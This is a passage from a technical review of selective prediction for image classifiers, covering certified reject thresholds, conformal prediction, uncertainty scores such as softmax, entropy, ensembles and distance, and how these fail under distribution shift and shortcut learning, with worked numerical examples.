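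Gogulapati used a separate set of images to fix 21 candidate thresholds for each of five scores before looking at any label in the calibration set, the labelled sample reserved for computing the bounds. With calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images, this made 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules. To make all 315 Clopper–Pearson bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, each one used $\delta$ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. Certifying a 5% risk therefore took 171 error-free predictions, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance.

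For each score and sample size, the procedure then picked, from the rules with a bound of at most 5%, the one that accepted the most calibration images. The last three columns show the share of test images that this rule accepted.

| Score | Error AUROC | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.923 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
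| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | not certified | not certified | 61.96% |
| All three signals | 0.881 | not certified | 67.67% | 80.61% |

Of 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors on those, or 1.8%. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.03%. On the test images, it accepted 84.82% and was wrong on 2.05% of those. The guarantee is based on the upper bound, since the 2.05% was measured on a single test set and could have been higher.

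Of the 250 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 178 without a mistake, just over the minimum of 171. A single error among them would have pushed its bound above 5%. No rule that used feature distance passed, because these rules ranked too many errors near the top, so those systems had to reject everything. Among the 5,000 test predictions that each score ranked highest, there were 8 errors for entropy, 34 for the combination of all three signals, and 48 for feature distance alone.

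Certification also reduced the entropy rule's coverage below what the 5% limit allowed on the test images. The version set for a looser 10% target accepted 93.97% of those images with an error rate of 4.45%. But that version had made 50 errors on 938 calibration images, or 5.3%, so no valid procedure could have certified it at 5% from that sample.

Surprisingly, adding distance made the ranking worse. Gogulapati suggests that distance mostly repeats the information in confidence, and that the logistic regression lets noise in the distances reorder the most confident predictions, but tested neither explanation. The study used one training run, one dataset, one network and, despite the name, no shifted images. Its simple distance measure ignores correlations between features. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop in error AUROC from adding distance to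 softmax and entropy, but this interval does not measure how much the drop would vary if the network were retrained.

A system can meet any error limit by rejecting nearly everything, so a buyer may also want a guarantee on the acceptance rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a joint guarantee on the risk and the acceptance rate. If no threshold meets both requirements, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible.

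### Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee

Conformal prediction, a popular method that also uses a calibration set, returns a set of classes for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. People sometimes mistake this guarantee for a limit on selective risk.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the basic recipe. For each of, say, 500 calibration images, we compute one minus the softmax value of the true class, which is large when the network gave that class a low value. We sort the 500 numbers and take the 451st smallest, because 90% of 501, rounded up, is 451. If that number is 0.75, we return every class with a softmax value of at least 0.25 for a new image. The speed-limit sign from the first section, with values of 0.72 for "30", 0.27 for "80" and 0.01 for "stop", gets the set {30, 80}.

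If the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its number is equally likely to land at any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a probability of at least 90% of landing within the first 451, which is the guarantee. This holds for any network, but a very inaccurate one produces large sets.

If a reject option accepts a prediction only when its set contains a single class, the 90% guarantee does not carry over to the accepted predictions, as Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. In a task with two classes, benign and malignant, the method could return only the correct class for 80% of patients, both classes for 10% and only the wrong class for 10%. The sets would then contain the truth 90% of the time, and 89% of the single-class answers would be right. But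 the method could also return both classes for 90% of patients and only the wrong class for the other 10%. The sets would still contain the truth 90% of the time, but every single-class answer would be wrong.

That second outcome is unlikely with a decent network. In the skin-lesion data that Mehrtens and colleagues tested, the single-class sets were correct more often than the overall target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence, which a designer could threshold directly. They recommend a binomial bound for setting that threshold.

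*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines rejection with prediction sets. The method first rejects the inputs with the lowest confidence, then builds a prediction set for each accepted input and guarantees a limit on the risk of those sets. Rejection can invalidate the argument about ranks, because if the confidence cutoff comes from the calibration images alone, the new image is no longer treated like the others. One version of the method therefore includes the new image's confidence when it computes the cutoff, which means repeating the calculation for every input. The other version computes both thresholds once and adds a safety margin, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set.

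On CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 70% and a risk limit of 10%, this reusable version had an observed risk of 9.6%. The sets for accepted images contained about 2.5 classes on average, and rejected inputs get no guaranteed set. Sets of that size may suit a doctor who wants a shortlist, but a car that has to act on one label would need a further rule.

Ordinary conformal methods have trouble guaranteeing the accuracy of single labels because they rely on a loss that only moves in one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can go up when the system rejects more predictions, as the ten-prediction example showed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on individual calibration examples.

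### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration inputs and future inputs are independent draws from the same population, and the designer fixed the candidate thresholds in advance, a threshold set with a binomial bound keeps the error rate among all future accepted inputs from that population within the limit with a probability of at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set. An unlucky calibration set can still yield a threshold that exceeds the limit, and any particular batch of accepted predictions can have an error rate above it.

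The basic conformal guarantee is looser in one respect, because it also averages over calibration sets. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the prediction sets from a single calibration would typically contain the true answer 88% to 92% of the time.

Both guarantees limit the average error rate over many inputs, not the chance of error on a single input. With a limit of 5%, the prediction for a blurred sign that barely passes the threshold might still have a 30% chance of being wrong, while thousands of clear signs keep the average low. More careful statistics cannot remove this limitation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) sets out earlier proofs for predictions of a number, such as a temperature. Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee a 90% chance of including the true value for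 every individual input only by returning ranges of infinite average length.

The same averaging can hide a group with a high error rate. A system that misclassifies 2% of 900 accepted daytime signs and 30% of 100 accepted night-time signs makes 48 errors in 1,000, which meets a 5% limit. Zhou and Wang found differences of this size in a detector of AI-generated images. At a threshold certified for a 20% limit overall, the error rate was at most 2% for fakes from two of the image generators and between 23% and 30% for fakes from two others. In Mehrtens and colleagues' skin-lesion data, the prediction sets met the overall target but contained the true class too rarely for melanoma, the most dangerous condition, and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

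A designer can certify each group separately, but each then needs enough labelled data. For the 43 German sign classes, certifying an error rate of at most 1% among accepted predictions of each class would take at least 299 error-free predictions per class, or 12,857 in total. If all 43 guarantees have to hold at once with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises this to 673 per class, or 28,939 in total. According to *Available Guardrails* (2026), whether the available data can certify anything at the level of detail the user wants should be settled before asking whether a certificate is valid.

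None of these guarantees holds if the population changes. A hospital that buys a system certified on another hospital's scans would need to certify it again on its own scans.

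## Uncertainty estimates used to rank predictions

A threshold with a guaranteed error rate can use any confidence score, but if the score gives high confidence to too many wrong predictions, the threshold has to reject most predictions to keep the guarantee. In the ShiftGuard comparison, certified coverage was 71% with one score and zero with another. The scores that need the least computation use only the class probabilities that the network already produces. Others need extra runs, extra networks or the training data, and are worth using only if they help reject enough additional errors.

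### Scores from one set of probabilities

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest of the $K$ softmax values for an input and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. The maximum softmax probability is $p_{(1)}$ itself, and the margin is $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. Entropy uses all the values:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and has a maximum of $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. High entropy means high uncertainty, so a reject option accepts the predictions with the lowest entropy. None of these scores requires another run of the network.

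With two classes, all three scores produce the same ranking. With more classes they can disagree completely, as these three signs and four classes show:

| | Class probabilities | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Sign B | 0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Sign C | 0.62, 0.36, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

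The maximum probability ranks C as the most reliable, the margin ranks B first, and entropy ranks A first because nearly all of A's probability is on two classes. If the probabilities are right and all errors are equally serious, the maximum probability gives the right order, by Chow's rule. For example, the prediction for A would be wrong 45% of the time and the one for C 38% of the time. Entropy or the margin can give a better order only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that that score happens to offset.

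Some designers combine two scores. The rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withholds the label of a four-class model if the maximum probability is below 0.6 or the entropy is above 1.0. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, the second condition can change the decision only when the maximum probability is between 0.60 and about 0.67, because at higher maximum probabilities the entropy of four classes can't exceed 1.0.

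### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times, with a different random selection each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the prediction counts as uncertain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) and *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods, both used 100 runs per image and set half of the values to zero in each. This can make a prediction take up to 100 times as much computation.

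A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights and with the training images in different orders. The ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities, and the reject option uses the maximum or the entropy of that average as its score. Averaging also changes the predicted class for some images, so using an ensemble instead of a single network changes the classifier as well as the score.

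For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one processor to train a single network and about 25 hours for an ensemble-based model. For CIFAR-10, the times were half an hour and five hours. Every network in the ensemble also has to process every new image. Some variants need less computation because they train ten final layers on top of one shared network, or compare the finished network with an earlier snapshot from the same training run. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists the snapshot comparison among its alternatives.

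Some studies use "ensemble" in a slightly different sense. *FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for detecting errors in medical image classification, measures how much the outputs of five cross-validation networks vary. Each network was trained on a different four fifths of the data, so their outputs can differ because of the training images as well as random differences in training.

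### Distance to training examples

Distance scores compare the features that a late layer computes for the new image with those of the training images. The simplest one is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. Trust Score, a method from 2018, uses a ratio instead:

$$\text{Trust Score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

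Suppose the network predicts "speed limit 30", the nearest training image of a 30 is at distance 2, and the nearest image of any other sign is at distance 5. The Trust Score is then 5/2 = 2.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. Before computing the distances, the method discards training images that lie far from the rest of their class, to reduce the effect of a few mislabelled examples. An image at distances of 20 and 50 would also score 2.5, even though it resembles nothing in the training set, so a high Trust Score does not rule out a novel input.

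Deep k-nearest neighbours repeats the search at several layers of the network. It counts how many of the neighbours have a label other than the predicted one, and compares this count with the counts for labelled calibration images. If the neighbours are mostly 80 signs at the early layers and mostly 30 signs only at the last layer, the prediction "speed limit 30" gets a low score.

These methods work with an already trained network, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every prediction. Storing 2,048 ResNet-50 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis distance needs much less space. It measures the distance to the average of each class and adjusts for how the features vary together, so the system stores only the averages and one matrix.

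### Disagreement between models and ambiguity in the data

Researchers call the uncertainty of ambiguous inputs aleatoric. Uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with novel inputs, is epistemic, and more training data could reduce it. Ensembles are popular partly because they seem to measure the two separately. If $p^{(m)}$ is the output of network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ outputs, then

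$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. With two networks and two classes, "30" and "80", the same total can split in very different ways:

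| First network | Second network | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The usual interpretation is that the sign in the first row really could be either one, while the sign in the last row has a clear answer that at least one network has not learned. The equation is always true, but this interpretation can be wrong. Both networks might return 0.5 and 0.5 because neither has learned to tell the signs apart, and the sign would then be wrongly treated as ambiguous. Networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistake. If they all assign 99% to "stop" for a patch of hedge, their disagreement is close to zero even though none of them has learned anything about hedges.

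The size of the disagreement also depends on the formula. Hofman and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a ten-network CIFAR-10 ensemble with entropy and with one minus the maximum probability, which can be split in the same way. They tested how well disagreement separated CIFAR-10 images from images of other things in CIFAR-100. With the same networks and images, the AUROC was 0.90 for entropy and 0.80 for the alternative. Ranking predictions by total uncertainty gave the same AURC with both formulas.

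If disagreement between the networks in an ensemble reflected uncertainty about the class probabilities, the true probabilities should usually lie within the range of the networks' outputs. Hofman and colleagues checked this on images that many people had labelled, using the share of votes for each class as the truth. The vote shares fell within the range of ten networks' outputs for 30.5% of artificial images of coloured shapes, but for only 3.6% of microscope images of mouse bone. The test is strict because the share for every class has to fall within the range, give or take half a percentage point. For example, an image on which all annotators agreed fails if no network gives that label a probability of at least 99.5%. Even so, the 3.6% result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the range of an ensemble's outputs covers its uncertainty about the class probabilities.

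A reject option can mostly avoid this dispute because ambiguity and ignorance both cause errors, so it can rank predictions by the two combined. The distinction matters more when deciding what to do after a rejection. More training images may help with signs the network has not learned, but a sign too blurred to read needs a better camera or a second photograph.

### SelectiveNet: learning to reject during training

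Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet to learn the classes and the rejections together, for a coverage that the designer chooses beforehand. Their reasoning was that a network that only has to answer 80% of inputs can specialise in those. Its layers feed three outputs, or heads:

- The prediction head $f$ returns the class probabilities.
- The selection head $g$ returns a number between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the prediction if this number is high enough.
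- The auxiliary head $h$ also predicts the class, but only during training.

For $m$ training images and a target coverage $c$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; c - \hat\phi\big)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single image and $\hat\phi$, the average of $g$ over the training images, is the current coverage. The fraction is the selective risk, with each image weighted by $g$. The network could make it small by accepting a few easy images and rejecting the rest, so the next term penalises coverage below the target. With $\lambda = 32$, the value in the experiments, and a target of 80%, a coverage of 75% adds 0.08 to the bracket and a coverage of 70% adds 0.32. Coverage above the target adds nothing.

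The last term makes the network learn from every image, including the ones it will reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without this term, training would focus on a share $c$ of the images before the lower layers had developed useful features, and the network would overfit to the wrong images. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and did not tune it.

The penalty controls coverage on the training images only. On CIFAR-10 test images, a network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2%. An ordinary softmax threshold chosen on the training images was even further off and accepted 64.2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected the coverage by resetting the threshold on $g$ with separate images, which did not need labels. The selective risks on CIFAR-10 were then:

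| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Maximum softmax probability | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |

At 70% coverage, this means about 22 errors instead of 29 among 7,000 accepted images. Dropout did no better than the softmax value despite its 100 runs per image. SelectiveNet was trained separately for each coverage, so a clinic moving from 80% to 90% would have to retrain it to get the benefit. The comparison also does not show whether the gain comes from $g$ ranking predictions better or from $f$ becoming more accurate on the easier images.

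### The gap to a perfect ranking

A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking its predictions well, and the reverse is also possible. The classifier from the first section, which is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, is calibrated but can't rank its predictions. If we halve every confidence of a classifier with a perfect ranking, we ruin its calibration, but it still ranks every error last.

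Rabanser and Papernot measure the distance at each coverage $c$. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is the accuracy that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have at that coverage, minus the actual accuracy. In the ten-prediction example from the second section, the network gets six of its top seven predictions right and a perfect ranking would get all seven right, so the gap at 70% coverage is about 14 percentage points. They prove that the gap measured on a test set is, with high probability, no larger than a sum of five terms:

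$$\hat\Delta(c) \;\le\; \text{Bayes} + \text{approximation} + \text{ranking} + \text{statistical} + \text{miscellaneous}$$

| Term | Source of the gap | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Inputs whose correct label is uncertain even for the best possible classifier | Repeated labels, if the labels are noisy |
| Approximation | A type of model too limited for the task | A larger network |
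| Ranking | A score that orders predictions differently from their true chance of being correct | An ensemble, or a score that uses internal features |
| Statistical | Chance variation in a limited sample | More validation data |
| Miscellaneous | Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training, adapting to the new data |

No score can close the whole gap. Suppose 100 distant signs look exactly alike, half of them are 30s and half are 80s, and the network answers "30" for all of them. A perfect ranking puts the 50 correct answers above the 50 wrong ones, but no score computed from identical images can do this. The bound also doesn't divide the gap exactly among its sources. A larger network, for example, may improve both the answers and their ranking, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that such interactions make it hard to assign the gap to one source.

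Only the ranking term depends on the order of the scores, so recalibration rarely helps. Many calibration methods replace each score $s$ with $\psi(s)$, where $\psi$ is an increasing function. This preserves the order of the scores, so the system accepts the same predictions at any given coverage.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it divides the logits rather than the final score, which can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, a sign with logits 3, 0 and −10 has a maximum probability of 0.95, and one with logits 4, 0 and 0 has 0.96. After dividing all logits by 2, the first has 0.82 and the second 0.79. The second falls further because it has two competing classes, and both gain probability when the logits shrink. According to earlier work that Rabanser and Papernot cite, such swaps have slightly improved error AUROC.

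Other methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives all scores within a range the same new value, so the system can no longer rank the predictions within that range. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately, also lowered error AUROC in the cited work.

Rabanser and Papernot compared the plain softmax score, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks and a method that relabels uncertain images during training. They ran these experiments on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap the most.

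Hofman and colleagues found a larger effect on ImageNet, where temperature scaling lowered the accuracy of accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages, from 92.7% to 91.4%. Temperature scaling cannot change any predicted class, so it probably lowered accuracy by changing the order in which predictions were ranked. Their benchmark ranks predictions by total uncertainty, typically entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all 1,000 classes and may be more sensitive to temperature than the maximum probability is. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average rose slightly, from 99.3% to 99.4%.

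A designer can check whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer is correct. If the second model detects errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain information about errors that is not reflected in the score.

### Does any score consistently beat the softmax value?

Authors who propose a new score usually report that it beats the maximum softmax probability, but independent comparisons have been less favourable. One reason is that many methods also change the classifier, which can change the number of errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticised the use of error AUROC to compare such methods because it ignores this change. In the paper's large comparison, the maximum softmax probability was often hard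 to beat.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets and also found that none, including Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and Trust Score, consistently beat the softmax baseline. Methods that improved calibration did not reliably improve error detection.

A more recent benchmark, published by Hofman and colleagues in November 2026, covers more methods. On ImageNet, they compared a single ResNet-50 with 23 alternatives and repeated each measurement with three random seeds. The table shows the accuracy of accepted predictions averaged over all coverages, which equals one minus the AURC.

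| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 93.5% | 99.7% |
| Ten final layers on one shared network | 90.2% | 99.4% |
| Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Evidential deep learning, in which one network also estimates how uncertain its probabilities are | 90.7% | 98.7% |

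Only four of the 23 methods beat the single network on both datasets. Three of these use ten fully trained networks: the deep ensemble and two methods that use the range of the ten outputs. The fourth, DDU, changes the training so that distances between features become more meaningful. DDU was designed to rank predictions by those distances, but this test ranked them by softmax entropy, so its small advantage (92.8% on ImageNet) is not evidence for distance scores.

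Deep ensembles are the strongest candidate. On ImageNet, they lowered the average selective risk from 7.3% to 6.5%, but they took about eight times as long to train and required running ten networks instead of one. Some of the gain probably comes from more accurate predictions, which also lower this measure, rather than from better ranking. A hospital that wants fewer accepted errors benefits either way, but it would still need to check whether one larger network could do as well for less money, which the benchmark did not test.

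The case for dropout is weak, since it did slightly worse than the plain softmax score in both the SelectiveNet experiments and this benchmark. *SpatialUQ* (2026) compared 14 methods on 25,596 chest X-rays, and dropout's AUROC for finding failures was 0.54, barely better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.78, and a combination of the paper's own method with entropy, confidence and another distance measure reached 0.87.

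Those last figures differ from the usual error AUROC because *SpatialUQ* counts as failures the quarter of images with the largest Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the true labels. A correct prediction made with low confidence can therefore count as a failure, which favours any score that includes the network's confidence. The good result for distance also conflicts with ShiftGuard's result on CIFAR-10, so a designer would have to test distance scores on their own data. The benchmark code by Steinmetz and colleagues is set up for such tests on medical images. It runs ten scores on eight internal test sets and several external ones, and reports error AUROC, AURC and AUGRC.

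The choice of network may matter more than the choice of score. Galil and colleagues (2023) compared 523 existing ImageNet classifiers. Networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another, consistently gave better uncertainty estimates than networks trained in other ways. A group of Vision Transformers did best. One of them was right on 99% of accepted images at 47% coverage, and on 95% at 80% coverage. A competing network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

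## Where uncertainty estimates fail

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used test images from the same source as the training images. A reject option can remove an error only if its confidence score is lower than those of most correct predictions, but some inputs produce errors with scores as high as any. The remedy for these confident errors depends on their cause.

### Inputs far from the training data

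Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this fact to prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as we like.

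Take an input $x$, multiply it by $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions have flat sides and no dents, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

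where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and one logit leads the other by $0.3\alpha - 1$. The confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 5$, 88% at 10 and 99.3% at 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. If we divide the logits by 2, the confidence reaches 99.3% at about $\alpha = 37$ instead of 20. Hein and colleagues conclude that a reject option based on the network's output will not catch these inputs.

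Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with networks trained on four sets of small images. They scaled up random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the networks. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Each network still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%.

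Real photographs of unfamiliar things had a milder effect. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise that they had altered to raise its confidence. The average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images and show other things, it stayed at 76%. A camera in use is more likely to meet unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs than noise, so this remedy leaves the more common case unsolved. (Images that somebody alters to mislead a network are the subject of a later section.)

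### Distribution shift

Fog, a new camera or a different hospital changes the images less drastically, but can still harm a reject option in two ways. If confidence no longer matches accuracy, a threshold chosen on familiar images may accept too many errors. If the ranking of predictions by confidence gets worse, even the best threshold for the new images will give a poor trade-off.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the loss of calibration when ImageNet test images were degraded with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. The median gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.2 percentage points for a single network, 7.2 after temperature scaling on clean images, and 3.2 for an ensemble of ten networks. Every method got worse as the distortions became stronger. In another test, they trained networks to recognise ten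 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 unknown classes to the test data. Ensembles did best again, but even their predictions with a confidence of at least 90% were right less than 65% of the time.

More recent work shows that the ranking gets worse too. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on distorted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images for cancer detection from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift became stronger, the accuracy of accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

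*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more extreme result for models that analyse satellite images. On clean images, more confident predictions were more often correct, but the benefit of rejecting the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the shift grew. For the most overconfident models, the benefit became negative because the rejected predictions were correct more often than the accepted ones, so rejecting at random would have been better.

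*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why softmax confidence misses these errors. One of the networks studied represents each image with 768 features, which softmax confidence reduces to a single number. Near any image, only one direction of change in the features affects that number, to a first approximation. An image can therefore be unusual in the other 767 directions without any noticeable effect on its confidence.

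That does not prove that the other directions contain useful information about errors. Softmax confidence already contains much of the information in distance scores. Shin and Kim measured distances to training images of the predicted class instead of to all training images. This improved the AUROC of the distance scores by 5.6 percentage points when they used the scores alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined them with softmax confidence. The result supports Gogulapati's suggestion that distance failed to help in ShiftGuard because it mostly repeated the information in the confidence.

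Shin and Kim's own score, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. Using only the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with softmax confidence, using a single weight tuned on clean images. The combination ranked errors at least as well as softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift, across five networks.

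The gains were largest for natural shifts, such as unusual photographs and artistic renderings of familiar objects, and for networks whose softmax confidence separated errors from correct predictions poorly. For two versions of the same Vision Transformer, AUROC rose by only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. CANARY therefore looks like a low-risk addition to softmax confidence, but these results do not show that it makes confidence reliable under distribution shift.

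### Finding where a model is still competent

A hospital with a new scanner would not want to reject every scan just because the scanner is new. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) look for a model's "competence region", the inputs from a new source that it can still handle. They trained classifiers on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and tested them on a kind they had left out, such as cartoons. The study covered 32 such tasks, with nine classifiers and nine scores for deciding which inputs to reject.

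Nobody has labels from the new source when choosing a threshold, so Müller and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table shows median results on four of the six datasets for softmax confidence and distance to the nearest training images. The accuracy columns show the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between accepted images from the new source and all familiar images.

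| Dataset | Softmax: coverage | Softmax: accuracy | Distance: coverage | Distance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 84% | −4 | 66% | 0 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 84% | −12 | 82% | −13 |
| DomainNet (several styles of image) | 94% | −8 | 85% | −6 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in new places) | 85% | −38 | 37% | −8 |

On the wildlife photographs, the softmax threshold still accepted 85% of the images, although accuracy on the accepted images was 38 points below its usual level. The distance threshold rejected nearly two thirds of the photographs, and accuracy on the rest was 8 points below its usual level. On OfficeHome, the two thresholds hardly differed.

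Müller and colleagues also compared the largest logit with ViM, which, like distance, uses the network's features, and found similar trade-offs between accuracy and coverage over a range of coverages. Much of the large advantage of feature-based scores on wildlife photographs at the fixed threshold therefore seems to come from rejecting more images when the source is unfamiliar, rather than from ranking predictions much better. A stricter threshold on the logit could have had a similar effect, but a designer can't know how strict to be without labels from the new source.

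Müller and colleagues tried to solve this by estimating, on familiar images, how likely an error is at each value of the score. They accepted only predictions whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the network's usual error rate. With ViM as the score, the accepted predictions reached the usual accuracy in most cases, but coverage was low. With the largest logit, their accuracy was often lower than usual. Classifiers trained specially for robustness were no more accurate on accepted images than an ordinary classifier.

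### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Scores such as ViM and nearest-neighbour distance come from research on novelty detection, which aims to detect whether an input comes from a different population than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods do not measure even that. Some treat high uncertainty as a sign of novelty, although a familiar input can be ambiguous. Others equate novelty with a large distance in feature space, which is a different property. They also argue that larger models, more data and combining the two types of score do not fix this problem.

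Even a perfect novelty detector would be a poor error detector. If a car with a network trained on German signs crossed into Austria, where some pictograms look slightly different, the detector would flag all of those signs, even the ones the network reads correctly. Back in Germany, it would not flag a distant sign that could be a 30 or an 80. Shin and Kim note that novelty detectors are consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting errors.

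But if an input belongs to none of the known classes, every label is wrong, so detecting that the input is novel also detects the error. When Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes to their tests, at shares of up to 25%, rejection based on ViM helped more than rejection based on softmax confidence. The case for a novelty score is therefore stronger for a road camera that will encounter unknown objects than for a system whose inputs always belong to a known class.

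### Shortcuts

A network can also make confident errors on inputs that are not novel at all. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube. A network that has to detect effusion on X-rays can learn to look for the tube. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 1,000 patients:

| | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tube visible | 450 | 50 |
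| No chest tube | 50 | 450 |

If the network relies only on the tube and learns these frequencies, it predicts "effusion" for every patient with a tube and "no effusion" for everyone else, always with 90% confidence. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so it is accurate and perfectly calibrated. But it misses all 50 patients with an untreated effusion, who most need the diagnosis. No confidence threshold can separate them from the 450 healthy patients without a tube, because both groups get the same confidence.

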